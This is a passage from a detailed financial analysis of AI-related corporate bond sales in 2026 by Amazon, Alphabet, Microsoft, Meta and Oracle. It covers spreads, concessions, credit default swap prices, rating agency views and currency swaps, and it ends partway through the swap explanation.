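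The cover ratios exaggerate the contrast between Aon and Amazon. In dollars, Aon's orders were only slightly larger than Amazon's peak of $62 billion. If Aon had sold $25 billion of bonds with the same orders, its ratio would have been 2.6, almost the same as Amazon's. The contrast is clearer in the prices. Investors accepted a much lower spread on Aon's bonds than the banks first offered, whereas Amazon had to pay a large concession. The average spread was about 115 basis points for AI-related borrowers and 78 for the investment-grade market, according to KSL's article.

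Aon differed from Amazon in almost every way that might have mattered to investors. It was borrowing for a single acquisition, which it planned to fund entirely with new debt, according to Insurance Business' *Aon makes £12.4 billion broker deal*. Investors therefore had less reason to expect another large bond sale within months. Fewer funds were probably near their limit for Aon, and its bonds let them invest in something other than AI. The success of Aon's sale rules out a general shortage of money, but it doesn't show which of these differences persuaded investors.

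In an August commentary on Advisor Perspectives (2026), the bond manager PIMCO compared dollar and euro bonds from Amazon and Alphabet. The dollar bonds had done worse, even though the risk of default is much the same in either currency. Hyperscalers made up nearly 5% of the dollar index but only 1.2% of the euro one, and PIMCO concluded that investors were tired of the dollar supply. Bloomberg had found in July that the companies' bonds were among the worst performers in every currency they used, including the euro. Still, the gap between the dollar and euro bonds points to causes that grow with the amount of debt, such as caps, index weights and the expectation of more bonds.

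The speed of the change helps separate those causes. BNY reports that Nvidia paid a concession of 5 basis points on its long bonds in mid-June, while Amazon paid more than 20 basis points three weeks later. Index weights and the supply of Treasuries hardly change in three weeks. Exposure limits can suddenly stop a fund from buying, but many funds would have had to reach their limits at about the same time. The main events between the two sales were the fall in SpaceX's bonds and Amazon's own surprise. BNY adds that the hedge fund Situational Awareness was unwinding its positions around then, which may have made buyers more nervous.

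Waiting for higher yields has the strongest support of these explanations. Investors at several firms said they were waiting, the arithmetic shows that it made sense, and those who waited could get a wider spread on Alphabet's bonds in August. However, fund managers have a reason to tell reporters that they will wait, because borrowers who believe them may offer higher yields.

Investors don't publish how close they are to their exposure limits, so the evidence that these limits were already reducing orders is mostly Moran's remark and Ablon's suggestion. A July presentation by MUFG (2026) lists the limits among ten reasons for the wider spreads, along with unexpected sales and heavy long-dated supply, but does not measure how much each contributed. The growth in index weights and long-dated supply is well documented, but its effect on orders is an inference.

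Amazon's surprise probably explains much of the shortfall on 7 July, but not why Alphabet still had to pay a concession as large as Amazon's in August, when it drew far more orders for its long bonds. Investors were ordering again by then, but they still wanted extra yield because they expected more bonds to follow.

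## How yields rose after July 2026 and what happened to orders

Orders recovered quickly after Amazon's weak sale on 7 July. Between August and November, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta each attracted at least about four dollars of orders for every dollar they borrowed. But they had to offer wider spreads over Treasuries to get those orders. The spread on Meta's thirty-year bond in November was nearly 0.9 percentage points wider than the spread on its bonds in April.

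### How a borrower can win back buyers

A company that expects too few orders can offer a wider spread, sell fewer bonds or sell bonds with shorter maturities. Suppose investors would buy $20 billion of its thirty-year bonds at a spread of 100 basis points, and another $10 billion for every 20 basis points it adds. It can then sell $25 billion at 110 basis points or $15 billion at 90. The smaller sale saves 20 basis points, but a company that still needs the other $10 billion has to sell more bonds later. Investors who expect that later sale may ask for a wider spread in the first one.

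The banks can offer a wider spread by starting with higher initial guidance, tightening it less than usual during the sale, or both.

Shorter bonds help because their buyers lose less if spreads widen. If spreads widened another 20 basis points, the holder of Amazon's five-year July bond would lose about 0.8% and the holder of the thirty-year one about 2.8%. Investors who fear more supply therefore need less compensation on the short bond. But the company takes on a different risk, since it has to repay the debt sooner or refinance it at a rate it can't know yet.

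### How one sale sets the price of the next

Because the new-issue concession is added to the spread on the company's existing bonds, each sale can raise the starting point for the next. Suppose the existing bonds trade at a spread of 100 basis points and the company sells new ones at 120. The existing bonds then fall in price until their spread is also close to 120. If the spread on both narrows to 105 before the company sells again, another concession of 20 brings the next bonds to 125. If the spread stays at 120, the same concession brings them to 140.

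In the second case, the company has never paid a concession of more than 20 basis points, yet its spread has risen by 40. Investors measure each concession from the latest trading level, which already includes the effect of earlier sales, so a company's borrowing costs can rise a lot even when its concessions stay steady.

The widening can stop or reverse if buyers decide the bonds have become cheap, as they seem to have done with Alphabet's in August.

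### Alphabet's sale in August

Alphabet sold $25 billion of bonds on 6 August, in ten tranches with maturities of two to 40 years. Orders peaked at about $115 billion, or 4.6 times the amount sold, and only Oracle and Amazon had drawn more orders for a single sale in 2026, according to Dina (2026), in *Alphabet raises $25bn in bonds to fund its AI build-out*. Only weeks earlier, Alphabet had raised its capital spending plan for the year to as much as $205 billion, which Dina says helped set off a sell-off in technology bonds.

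The banks first offered the longest bond at 155 basis points over Treasuries, then tightened the spread to 130. The initial guidance was up to 40 basis points above the spread on Alphabet's existing bonds, according to 第一财经's *Alphabet巨额债券发行吸引约1150亿美元认购需求* (2026). If the full 40 applied to the longest bond, comparable Alphabet bonds were trading at a spread of about 115 before the sale, and the final concession, or extra spread over those bonds, was about 15. Other estimates put the concession on the long bonds above 20, which would put the spread on the existing bonds slightly below 110.

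On these estimates, very roughly half of the 35-basis-point rise since Alphabet's February sale happened in trading before August, and the rest came from the concession.

Amazon also offered about 40 basis points extra in its first guidance in July, and its orders peaked at $62 billion. Alphabet sold the same amount but drew almost twice as much in orders, so the size of the opening offer can't explain the difference. Alphabet's S&P rating is one step higher, which probably helped a little. Investors may also have found its bonds more attractive because spreads on existing bonds had already widened.

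Alphabet told investors through its banks that it planned to sell bonds in the US market twice a year. According to 第一财经, the statement was probably meant to ease worries about a flood of new technology debt. Since Alphabet had already sold dollar bonds in February, buyers could infer that no more would follow until 2027. Amazon's July statement that it had met its dollar needs for the year covered a shorter period and left open the possibility of an opportunistic sale.

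Alphabet seems to have kept its promise to stay out of the US bond market, which spared dollar investors a third sale. *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout's Debt Challenge* (Moltzen, 2026) lists it among four companies that together borrowed $50 billion and €15 billion between 29 October and 5 November. Microsoft, Oracle and Meta borrowed all of the dollars, so Alphabet must have borrowed in euros. The promise did not limit Alphabet's total debt.

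### The gap between AI borrowers and the rest of the market

None of the large, highly rated hyperscalers sold dollar bonds in September. Microsoft's sale on 29 October was the first from this group since Alphabet's twelve weeks earlier, according to 张 in *微软时隔逾九年重返美国高评级债市，拟筹资至少250亿美元，盘前涨幅收窄至1.3%*. If spreads had widened only because investors needed time to absorb new bonds, the pause should have given spreads time to narrow.

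Spreads for AI-related borrowers were still wide in late September, averaging about 115 basis points by Goldman Sachs's measure, compared with 78 for the investment-grade market as a whole. KSL reported that spreads outside AI were near record lows.

Part of the gap exists because hyperscalers rely heavily on long bonds, which have wider spreads. TwentyFour Asset Management's maturity figures and Murugaboopathy's median spreads together suggest that the additional long debt raises the hyperscalers' average spread by about 15 basis points, or two fifths of the gap. However, Goldman's group includes other AI borrowers, whose maturities may differ.

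The gap should have run in the opposite direction based on credit ratings, because S&P rates Alphabet, Amazon and Meta double-A, higher than most investment-grade companies. Russell Brownback, deputy chief investment officer for global fixed income at BlackRock, described some AI deals as double-A borrowers paying spreads closer to triple-B levels, according to KSL. He attributed the wider spreads to supply and demand.

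Colby Stilson, head of fixed income at the investment firm Brown Advisory, said his team needed to be very sure before buying hyperscaler debt, because more bonds were still to come and because he could not see what return the companies would earn on their investment. A lower forecast of bond supply would remove only the first of these worries.

### Three sales in four trading days

Microsoft, Oracle and Meta then sold $50 billion of dollar bonds between Thursday 29 October and Tuesday 3 November. The table compares their sales with Alphabet's. Guidance and final spreads are for the longest bond in each sale, in basis points over Treasuries. Microsoft's guidance comes from 张 and its ratio from *Storslam för Microsoft* (Söderlund, 2026). Oracle's guidance comes from *甲骨文(ORCL.US)重返债市！拟发100亿美元债券，为AI基建“补血”* (智通财经, 2026), and Meta's orders and spreads come from *Meta拟发行150亿美元跨境债 认购订单达发行规模3.9倍*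 (观点网, 2026).

| Date | Company | Amount | Peak orders | Cover ratio | Longest bond | First guidance | Final spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 August | Alphabet | $25 billion | $115 billion | 4.6 | 40 years | 155 | 130 |
| 29 October | Microsoft | $25 billion | – | over 4 | 40 years | up to 135 | – |
| 2 November | Oracle | $10 billion | – | – | 20 years | about 360 | – |
| 3 November | Meta | $15 billion | $58 billion | 3.9 | 30 years | 250 | 220 |

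Shortly before the companies offered their bonds, Microsoft published its quarterly results, Meta also reported results, and Oracle set out its spending plans at an investor day on 28 October. Lenders therefore had recent information to work from, but the timing also meant that three companies sought money within days of one another.

Microsoft was selling its first bonds since 2017, so funds that were close to their limits on other hyperscalers could still buy them. Even so, InternetUA's *Microsoft уперше за дев'ять років виходить на ринок облігацій* (2026) reported that the first guidance on its forty-year bond was level with comparable bonds from Alphabet and Amazon, which have lower ratings. If the banks tightened the spread by 20 to 25 basis points, as they had for Amazon and Alphabet, Microsoft ended at 110 to 115 basis points. Alphabet, rated one step lower by S&P, had paid 95 in February.

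If exposure limits were holding orders down, Microsoft, which had no recent bonds, should have had a much higher ratio than Alphabet. Alphabet had sold more than $114 billion of debt since the start of 2025, more than any other AI-related borrower by Dina's account. Its ratio was 4.6, and Söderlund's "more than four" for Microsoft looks similar. The comparison is imperfect because Alphabet offered a higher spread, but it gives little support to the idea that limits were the main constraint.

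**Oracle** tried almost every way to attract buyers at once. It sold $10 billion of bonds, compared with $25 billion in February, and offered nothing longer than twenty years. It still had to open at about 360 basis points on the longest tranche, compared with guidance of about 225 for the forty-year bond it sold in February. The final coupons on its five fixed-rate series ranged from 7.000% to 8.650%, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Prices $20 Billion in Stock and Senior Notes* (2026).

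All three companies sold bonds due in 2046, so their prices are easy to compare. Moltzen gives coupons of 6.15% for Microsoft, 7.35% for Meta and 8.65% for Oracle. The sales were so close together that Treasury yields can have moved only a little between them, so nearly all of the difference in coupons comes from the spread over Treasuries. Meta paid about 120 basis points more than Microsoft, and Oracle paid about 130 more than Meta.

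Credit ratings explain this pattern poorly. Meta is three steps below Microsoft on S&P's scale and six steps above Oracle, yet the gap in price between Meta and each company is almost the same. Investors were evidently charging Meta for something its rating did not reflect, most likely the amount it planned to spend and the number of bonds they expected it to sell.

### Meta's bonds in April and November

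On 3 November, Meta sold $15 billion of bonds against peak orders of $58 billion. In April it had sold $25 billion against peak orders of $96 billion. The amount sold and the orders both fell by about 40%, so the ratio of orders to bonds sold only moved from 3.8 to 3.9. 观点网 noted that this was about the average peak ratio for large American technology companies during the year.

Even after the banks cut the spread by 30 basis points from the first guidance, Meta's 2056 bond paid 2.2 percentage points over Treasuries, nearly 0.9 points more than its April bonds. Moody's rated the new bonds Aa3 and expected Meta to hold more cash than debt, according to Reuters' *Meta raises $15 billion in five-part US bond sale* (2026). The higher spread was therefore not the result of a downgrade. 东方财富网's *Meta首次进军欧元债券市场 530亿欧元认购需求创历史纪录* (2026) reported that the €9 billion of euro bonds Meta sold the next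 day drew a record €53 billion of orders, also at a clearly higher premium than its peers paid.

A spread of 220 basis points is wide even by the standard of Brownback's September remark. In June, SpaceX, which S&P rates four steps below Meta, sold a bond of the same maturity at a spread of 175 basis points, although that spread passed 200 within days.

Anyone who bought a thirty-year Meta bond in April lost money on paper. If the bond had a coupon of about 6% and its yield rose by 0.9 percentage points, its price would fall by about 11%, or nearly two years of interest. The actual loss depends on how closely yields on the old bonds followed those on the new ones and on what happened to Treasury yields.

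Only a small part of the increase can have been concession. In early November, according to 财联社, Goldman Sachs put the concession on new AI deals at up to 18 basis points, near the level for junk bonds and over four times the 2026 investment-grade average of about 4. The 18 figure is probably an average for a deal or a period, because some long tranches had paid more than 20 in the summer. If Meta paid 18, the concession accounts for about a fifth of the rise since April, and the other 70 basis points or so had already built up in the trading of its existing bonds.

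Meta's cover ratio, like Nordstrom's in 2020, means little without the price at which investors placed their orders. When investors become more reluctant, the banks can raise the spread guidance until they expect enough orders, so the ratio may stay near 4 while the spread rises by almost a percentage point. A chart of cover ratios alone would show the July fall reversing in August but would leave out the rise in Meta's spread.

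This account helps explain Amazon's ratio of 2.5. Its banks had raised the guidance, but not by enough to attract the orders they wanted, so weak demand resulted in fewer orders, whereas in November it resulted in a wider spread.

The sales also exceeded the forecasts investors had relied on. Goldman counted $67 billion of hyperscaler bonds in a single week, which matches Moltzen's $50 billion and €15 billion at the exchange rate of the time. Goldman's total for the year reached $296 billion, which equals Brill's $229 billion plus that week's sales. This was above the top of Goldman's own forecast range, and its September figures had implied only about $262 billion. Goldman warned that spreads were more likely to widen than to narrow in the weeks before December.

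### Treasury yields added to the cost

A company that sells a bond pays the Treasury yield plus a spread. Amazon's ten-year bond in July had a coupon of 5.30% and a spread of 80 basis points, so the ten-year Treasury yielded about 4.5%. The Treasury yield had risen to 5.31% by 5 October and then fell to 5% on 26 October, as Ehsan reported in *AI Is Pushing Corporate Bond Sales to an All-Time Record* (2026). A company borrowing at July's spread would therefore have paid about half a percentage point more in late October.

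Meta's five-year notes in November had a coupon of 5.85%, compared with 4.80% for Amazon's in July. If five-year Treasury yields rose by about as much as ten-year ones, that rise accounts for roughly half of the 1.05-point difference. The rest came from a general widening of spreads on AI bonds and any extra yield investors demanded from Meta compared with Amazon.

Companies that sold bonds at low interest rates years ago will pay more to refinance them. Moltzen lists four bonds that Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon must repay in the first half of 2027. They total $9.5 billion and carry interest rates of 1.2% to 3.3%, which comes to about $276 million a year in interest. If the companies replaced them all at 5.85%, the rate Meta pays on five-year bonds, the interest would double to about $556 million. Oracle would pay a higher rate than that on its share. Most of this increase would have happened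 even without worries about AI, because Treasury yields were much lower when the old bonds were issued.

### What the extra spread costs

The table shows the extra interest a company pays each year if its spread rises by 0.2 percentage points, roughly the concession Amazon paid on its longest bonds, or by 0.9 points, roughly the increase in Meta's spread since April. It compares this interest with capital expenditure of $200 billion, which is Alphabet's plan for 2026 and was Amazon's until late July.

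| Increase in spread | Extra interest on $15 billion | Extra interest on $25 billion | Share of $200 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 points | $30 million a year | $50 million a year | 0.015% to 0.025% |
| 0.9 points | $135 million a year | $225 million a year | 0.07% to 0.11% |

An extra 0.9 points on $25 billion of bonds adds $225 million a year in interest, which a company with capital expenditure of $200 billion a year spends in about ten hours. Even if all the bonds had thirty-year terms, the extra interest would total $6.75 billion over their life, just over 3% of one year's capital expenditure.

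For the five companies together, an extra 0.9 points on all $296 billion would cost about $2.7 billion a year, or just 0.3% of the roughly $820 billion they plan to spend. This overstates the cost, since Alphabet's spread rose by only 0.35 points between February and August. But the cost accumulates as the companies borrow more, and the $420 billion that Goldman expects them to borrow in 2027 would add another $3.8 billion a year at the same extra spread.

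Comparing interest with capital expenditure helps show whether a company can afford the interest, but a manager deciding whether to build a data center would compare the interest with the data center's expected income. The data center in the earlier example costs $10 billion and brings in $3 billion a year after running costs. If the company borrows the entire $10 billion, an extra 0.9 points costs $90 million a year, or 3% of that income. A project this profitable would go ahead anyway. One that brings in half as much would lose 6% of its income, but it would be a bad investment even without the extra interest if its equipment lasts five years. The extra spread changes the decision only for projects close to breaking even.

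To get a lower interest rate, Amazon sold $13 billion of convertible bonds, which holders can exchange for Amazon shares, at 0.75% on 1 December. Hürriyet Daily News' *Amazon prices $13 billion convertible bond sale* reported that the bonds mature in January 2030 and convert at about $341 a share, 30% above that day's closing price. Investors accept the low rate because they can profit if the shares rise far enough.

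The convertibles save Amazon less than their low coupon suggests, because the company also planned to spend about $1.39 billion on hedging contracts to limit the dilution of existing shareholders. Amazon's ordinary three-year bond in July had a coupon of 4.60%. At that rate, $13 billion would cost $598 million a year in interest, compared with $97.5 million for the convertibles, a difference of about $1.56 billion by the time they mature. The hedging would offset most of that saving, although ordinary bonds would probably have cost more in December than in July.

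Higher yields alone are therefore unlikely to slow spending at Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft or Meta. Oracle is less able to absorb higher borrowing costs. Its 2046 bonds yield 2.5 percentage points more than Microsoft's, which amounts to an extra $250 million a year in interest for every $10 billion borrowed, and it has less profit from other businesses to cover the difference. In November it also relied less on lenders, raising about as much from new shares as from bonds. For a company in that position, the amount investors will lend may limit building plans before the interest rate does.

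## Whether the companies became riskier to lend to

Spreads can widen because investors already own too many bonds from the same few companies and demand extra yield to buy more, even though the companies are as likely to repay as before. A buyer who holds such a bond to maturity keeps all of the extra yield. Spreads can also widen because lenders think the companies have become more likely to default, in which case part of the extra yield only covers the losses they expect.

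Most of the fund managers Reuters quoted in September described an oversupply. Russell Brownback of BlackRock attributed the wide spreads to supply and demand, while Loren Moran and Lon Erickson talked about exposure limits and the pace of new bond sales. JPMorgan's July note was also about how many more bonds insurers had room for. Some investors thought the debt would be safe even if AI failed commercially. In January, before most of the year's borrowing, John Lloyd of the investment firm Janus Henderson said in City AM's *Big Tech’s AI borrowing boom tests US bond market* (2026) that "if AI blows up, it will be bad for their equity," but he expected their credit to stay solid.

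Apollo's chief economist thought lenders were repricing the risk of the companies themselves. In *The Market Is Asking Questions*, Slok (2026) attributed the rising cost of insuring AI companies' debt to investors' doubts about whether the spending would pay off before the equipment lost its value, whether borrowing would become too expensive to justify more data centers, and whether demand for computing would level off below the capacity under construction. Expensive borrowing is partly a supply problem, but the other two doubts concern whether the companies will earn enough to repay.

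### What default insurance costs

Slok's main evidence is the price of credit default swaps (CDS). The buyer of a CDS pays the seller a quarterly fee and receives the full face value of the bonds if the borrower defaults, as *Oracle and CoreWeave Credit Default Swap Spreads Widening* (2025) explains. In May, five-year protection on Meta cost 73 basis points a year, or $73,000 for every $10 million of debt, according to Briefs, a newsletter that retold Bloomberg's reporting.

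The fee gives a rough estimate of the chance of default. Suppose a seller expects a company's bonds to be worth 40 cents on the dollar after a default, a common assumption for unsecured debt. The seller would lose 60 cents for each dollar insured. To break even, the annual fee has to equal that loss multiplied by the chance of a default during the year, so:

annual default probability ≈ CDS price / (1 − recovery rate)

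In early August, CDS on Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta traded at around 80 basis points, Ranganathan of Reuters reported in *Oracle Corp goes for high-stakes ratings gamble in AI strategy*. If lenders lose 60% of what they are owed in a default, that price implies a default probability of about 1.3% a year (0.8% / 0.6), or about 6.5% over five years.

That is almost certainly too high as a forecast, because companies with ratings like these have defaulted within five years far less often than one time in fifteen. Sellers want compensation for uncertainty as well as for the average loss, so the price includes a risk premium. If 30 of the 80 basis points were premium, the implied chance of default would fall to about 0.8% a year. Nobody can observe the premium directly, so a rise in the price doesn't by itself show whether the premium, the chance of default, or both increased.

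Meta's CDS price in May suggests that the premium can be large. Protection on an index of investment-grade companies cost only 52 basis points, although their average rating was BBB+, four steps below Meta's. If CDS prices measured only default risk and the ratings were roughly right, Meta should have been cheaper to insure than the index. Andrew Weinberg of the hedge fund Saba Capital told Bloomberg that the market was "inefficient". Meta's rating may instead have been too generous, and S&P did become more cautious about Meta in October.

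### The gap between hyperscalers and banks

*Apollo警告：云计算巨头信用风险悄然攀升* (鲍) reports Apollo's finding that the gap between hyperscaler and bank CDS spreads widened from close to zero in October 2025 to about 60 basis points in early September 2026. Bank spreads had stayed near 40 basis points, so hyperscaler spreads must have risen from about 40 to about 100. If none of that increase were risk premium, the hyperscalers' annual default risk would have risen by a percentage point.

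Oracle may account for a good part of the gap. Its CDS had recently reached 215 basis points when Ranganathan put CDS on the other four companies at about 80. The simple average of all five was therefore 107, which was 67 above the banks, but the gap was only 40 without Oracle. Apollo leaves Oracle out of some of its measures. If it did so here, CDS on the other four companies must have risen by about another 20 basis points in a month.

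In Apollo's *Hyperscaler CDS Widening Is Not a Dealer Inventory Story*, Slok also argued that hedging by underwriters did not explain the rise in hyperscaler CDS prices. A bank that underwrites a bond sale may end up holding some of the bonds, and it can buy CDS on the company to protect itself until it sells them. Enough of this hedging would raise CDS prices even if nobody expected a default. But banks are the largest issuers of investment-grade bonds, Slok argued, so the same hedging should have raised the price of CDS on banks too, and those prices hardly moved.

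This doesn't follow, because banks have been large borrowers for decades, so their CDS prices in October 2025 already reflected whatever hedging their bonds cause. Prices move when hedging increases, and the hyperscalers' borrowing had surged. City AM reported in January that banks would probably borrow less in 2026, because new rules let them hold less capital.

The hyperscaler CDS market was also much newer. IFR reported that trading in Meta's CDS began within hours in late 2025, as investors looked for protection after its borrowing jumped, and that a market for Nvidia's followed in mid-November. A large hedge moves the price more in a new market with few sellers than in an established one. Apollo's comparison also starts when investors had barely begun trading some of these contracts.

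Slok may still be right about underwriters. BNY's *Hyperscaler credit* found that dealers were net short of corporate bonds, meaning they had sold more than they owned, at a time when heavy issuance would normally leave them holding extra. As a group, they had no unsold bonds to protect. But the figure covers all corporate bonds, so individual dealers could have held a lot of hyperscaler debt.

Underwriters aren't the only ones who hedge. In March S&P Global (2026) described growing interest in CDS from investors, insurers and companies' treasury teams as well as banks. MUFG found in July that banks and institutions were increasingly using CDS, rather than bonds, to hedge direct and indirect exposure to hyperscalers. Bank of America's trading in hyperscaler CDS had grown tenfold since the start of 2025, according to Briefs. A bank that has lent to several data centers may buy CDS on their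 main tenant only because too much of its lending depends on that company. Such buying can raise the price of default insurance, but the underlying problem is still oversupply.

A glut of bonds can also raise CDS prices more directly. When a bond pays clearly more than its CDS costs, an investor can buy both and earn the difference with nearly no default risk. As more investors do this, they bid up the price of CDS. Amazon's July sale suggests that the bond spread and the CDS price were already close. Its five-year bond paid 55 basis points over Treasuries. One of its three-year tranches paid 40 over Treasuries and the other paid 58 over SOFR. If the same 18-point difference applies at five years, the five-year bond paid about 73 over SOFR, not far from the roughly 80 that CDS cost a month later.

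The steady bank CDS rule out a general rise in worry about corporate defaults. The rise in the cost of insuring hyperscalers' debt therefore had a cause specific to them, which could have been their bond sales or their spending.

### Debt compared with earnings

The companies' accounts are a more direct guide to whether they can repay. Brill calculated that hyperscalers' debt had risen by $365 billion since the end of 2024, while their annual earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization (EBITDA) had grown by $323 billion. Depreciation and amortization are yearly charges for the cost of long-lived assets. Brill, whose firm may own these companies' bonds, wrote that the growth in earnings had "nearly matched" the growth in debt.

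The new debt equals 1.13 times the extra annual EBITDA, or about fourteen months of it. The two figures cannot cancel out, because the debt remains until the company repays it, while EBITDA covers only one year and may be lower the next.

Analysts define leverage as the ratio of debt to EBITDA. Suppose a group of companies owed $300 billion and had EBITDA of $600 billion, a ratio of 0.5. Adding $365 billion to the debt and $323 billion to EBITDA would raise the ratio to 0.72. Ranganathan considers leverage a sign of financial strain only when it is above 4. The interest would also be manageable. At 5.5%, the additional debt would cost about $20 billion a year, or 6% of the additional EBITDA.

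This measure is limited because EBITDA leaves out the cost of the chips. In the earlier example, a $10 billion data center that brings in $1.5 billion a year for five years never recovers its cost, yet it raises annual EBITDA by $1.5 billion from the day it opens. The companies also can't use most of their EBITDA to repay debt while they are spending it on construction. Low leverage means that they could pay their lenders if they stopped building, but not that the data centers are worth what they cost.

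### S&P's warning about Meta

On 30 October, S&P changed the outlook on Meta's AA- rating from stable to negative, which means it may lower the rating within two years but is not considering an immediate cut. A one-step cut would leave Meta at A+, still far above junk. IANS's *S&P turns negative on Meta credit-rating outlook over AI spending concerns* (2026) reported that S&P expected Meta's leverage to rise from about 0.1 in 2025 to more than 1.0 in 2027, as capital expenditure grew from $140 billion in 2026 to over $225 billion in 2027.

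S&P mainly objected that Meta had fewer ways than its peers to make money from AI. Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet rent computing power to other companies, so a new data center can bring in revenue as soon as it has customers. Meta gets nearly all of its revenue from advertising. It was planning a cloud business and had discussed subscriptions and commissions on transactions, according to 凤凰网's *标普下调Meta AA-评级展望至负面* (2026). Meta spokesperson Kamran Mumtaz disagreed with S&P and pointed to the company's product and business opportunities.

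Meta sold its $15 billion of dollar bonds four days after the warning, and S&P's doubts help explain why it paid so much more than Microsoft. Default was still very unlikely. Meta's leverage would be just over 1, less than a quarter of Oracle's, and Moody's kept its Aa3 rating on the new bonds. But investors lending for thirty years have reason to care about a tenfold rise in leverage, even from a very low level, because nobody knows when the rise will stop.

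S&P Global Ratings' higher grades for Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon depend partly on a forecast. S&P generally assumes that revenue will grow faster and capital expenditure will grow more slowly in 2028. If that happens later, the companies will have borrowed more by then than S&P now expects.

### Oracle

The evidence of increased risk is much clearer for Oracle. It reported debt of $129.5 billion for the financial year ending in May 2026, about 4.3 times its EBITDA, while the other four hyperscalers all had ratios below 1. Some analysts thought investors were worried only about Oracle. Advisor Perspectives' *Is There Really Carnage in Hyperscaler Credit?* (2026), published in early August, found that spreads on the other four companies' bonds had been fairly flat since the start of 2025 and were no wider than the average for AA-rated bonds. The view that the worry was limited to Oracle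 was harder to defend by November, after Meta's sale.

S&P cut Oracle to BBB- in July after admitting that it had "underestimated the scale of the investments" Oracle needed to make. S&P had expected capital expenditure of $60 billion in the current financial year, but Oracle announced at least $90 billion. According to PPC Land, S&P gave the rating a stable outlook because it expected profits to improve as data centers opened and believed Oracle would issue more shares if its rating came under pressure.

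The agencies disagree about how close Oracle is to trouble:

| Agency | Rating | Its view of Oracle's leverage |
|---|---|---|
| S&P | BBB- | could downgrade if it stays above 4.5 |
| Moody's | Baa2, negative outlook | could approach 5 temporarily |
| Fitch | BBB | negative action if it stays above 3.5, or above 4 with rents included |

They calculate leverage differently, so the levels aren't directly comparable. S&P analyst Andrew Chang expected Oracle's ratio to peak at 4.4, just below the agency's downgrade threshold of 4.5. The ratio would reach 4.5 if Oracle's debt matched his forecast but its EBITDA fell short by just over 2%. S&P would lower the rating only if it expected the ratio to stay above that threshold. Koharki (2026) argued in *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call* that the agency was already too lenient.

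A further downgrade would cost Oracle money. The interest rate on a $10 billion credit line depends on its rating, and so does the funding of a Michigan data center with $14 billion of debt, Ranganathan reported. Many funds that may hold only investment-grade debt would also have to sell its bonds if enough agencies rated Oracle junk. Oracle had about $117 billion of bonds in Bloomberg's US investment-grade index in July, more than any other nonfinancial company, according to 赵 in *AI风向标！甲骨文债券CDS升至历史新高*.

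The most specific danger is that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, might not pay Oracle. OpenAI accounts for about half of the $638 billion of future revenue that Oracle had under contract in May. Oracle rents data centers for 15 to 19 years but signs customers for at most five. If OpenAI ran out of money, Oracle would still owe the rent and might have to find new customers at lower prices. *AI boom hits a wall on Wall Street* (Ma, 2026) reported at the end of October that OpenAI had cut its fundraising target.

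The price of insuring Oracle's debt rose sharply in the second half of the year. The default probabilities in the table assume a 40% recovery and are not adjusted for the risk premium, so they are upper estimates. The March and July prices come from ICE, the August price from Ranganathan, and the December price from Markit, as 东方财富网's *甲骨文5年期信用违约互换利差升至历史新高* (2026) reported.

| 2026 | Five-year CDS, basis points | Implied default within a year | Implied default within five years |
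|---|---|---|---|
| 27 March | 198 | 3.3% | 15% |
| 17 July | 198 | 3.3% | 15% |
| Early August, recent high | 215 | 3.6% | 17% |
| 4 December | 385 | 6.4% | 28% |

Even the December figure is less than half of the 60% or more that CDS prices implied in October for CoreWeave, a smaller company that rents out AI chips, according to Econbrowser's *Insurance for AI Hyperscaler Debt, et al* (2026). Oracle's CDS did not close above their March peak until 17 July, ten days after Amazon's weak sale, so investors were not unusually afraid of an Oracle default when they ordered so few of Amazon's bonds.

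### Testing the two explanations

Spreads were still wide well into the twelve-week pause between Alphabet's and Microsoft's dollar bond sales. On 15 October, Reuters' *Cost of AI default insurance spikes as data centre confidence wobbles* (2026) reported that the cost of insuring American technology debt had reached record levels. This is evidence against a temporary glut of bonds as the cause. But investors knew that the companies would soon borrow again, and the bonds they expected the next year could have kept spreads wide even during the pause.

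Comparing the companies is a better test. By Brill's count, before the November sales Amazon had borrowed about $99 billion in 2026 and Alphabet about $80 billion, while Meta and Oracle had borrowed $25 billion each. Yet Meta and Oracle paid the highest spreads, so the supply of bonds alone can't have set them. Expected borrowing doesn't explain the difference either, because Alphabet plans to spend more in 2027 than S&P expects Meta to spend.

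The companies' debt levels fit the pattern better. 鲍 gives forecasts of debt relative to shareholders' equity of 7% for Microsoft, 13% for Alphabet, 23% for Amazon and 34% for Meta. When Microsoft and Meta sold dollar bonds within a few days of each other, Microsoft borrowed far more cheaply. Investors were distinguishing between companies by how well they could carry their debt, which they would have little reason to do if they weren't at all worried about default.

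Good evidence still supports oversupply as the explanation for Amazon and Alphabet. PIMCO found that their dollar bonds had done worse than their euro bonds, although a default would hurt holders of both. Alphabet also drew $115 billion of orders in August once it offered a wider spread. The most likely explanation is that the two companies' extra yield mainly paid investors to hold more of their bonds, and to a lesser extent paid them for the risk that AI spending would disappoint.

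The evidence up to December suggests that Oracle, by contrast, did become riskier to lend to. In November it sold only $10 billion of bonds and raised about as much from new shares, which should have eased worries about supply and made its lenders safer. Yet on 4 December its CDS rose by 21 basis points to a record, and its bonds due in 2031 yielded 8.47%. BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide* linked the moves to investors' worries about AI spending and to reports that OpenAI had missed its fourth-quarter revenue goal by nearly 20%. Weak sales at OpenAI could eventually force Oracle to borrow more, but they more immediately threaten the revenue Oracle needs to pay its existing lenders.

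## Money raised outside the dollar bond market

Oracle raised half of its November funding by selling shares. The other hyperscalers also sold shares, borrowed in currencies other than the dollar, and rented data centers that outside investors had paid for. However, BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) describes corporate bond markets as the hyperscalers' primary source of financing.

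### How borrowing in another currency works

A company that sells a bond in euros must pay interest and principal in euros. If it needs dollars, it can sign a currency swap, a contract with a bank to exchange the two currencies now and exchange them back later at the same rate. Suppose a company borrows €1 billion for five years at 4.3%, when a euro buys $1.12. It could give the bank the €1 billion for $1.12 billion, then exchange the same amounts back after five years to repay the bond.

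1. On the first day, the company gives the bank €1 billion and receives $1.12 billion.
2. Each year, the bank pays the company €43 million, which the company passes on to its bondholders. In return, the company pays the bank interest in dollars.
3. After five years, the company returns the $1.12 billion and gets back €1 billion to repay the bondholders.

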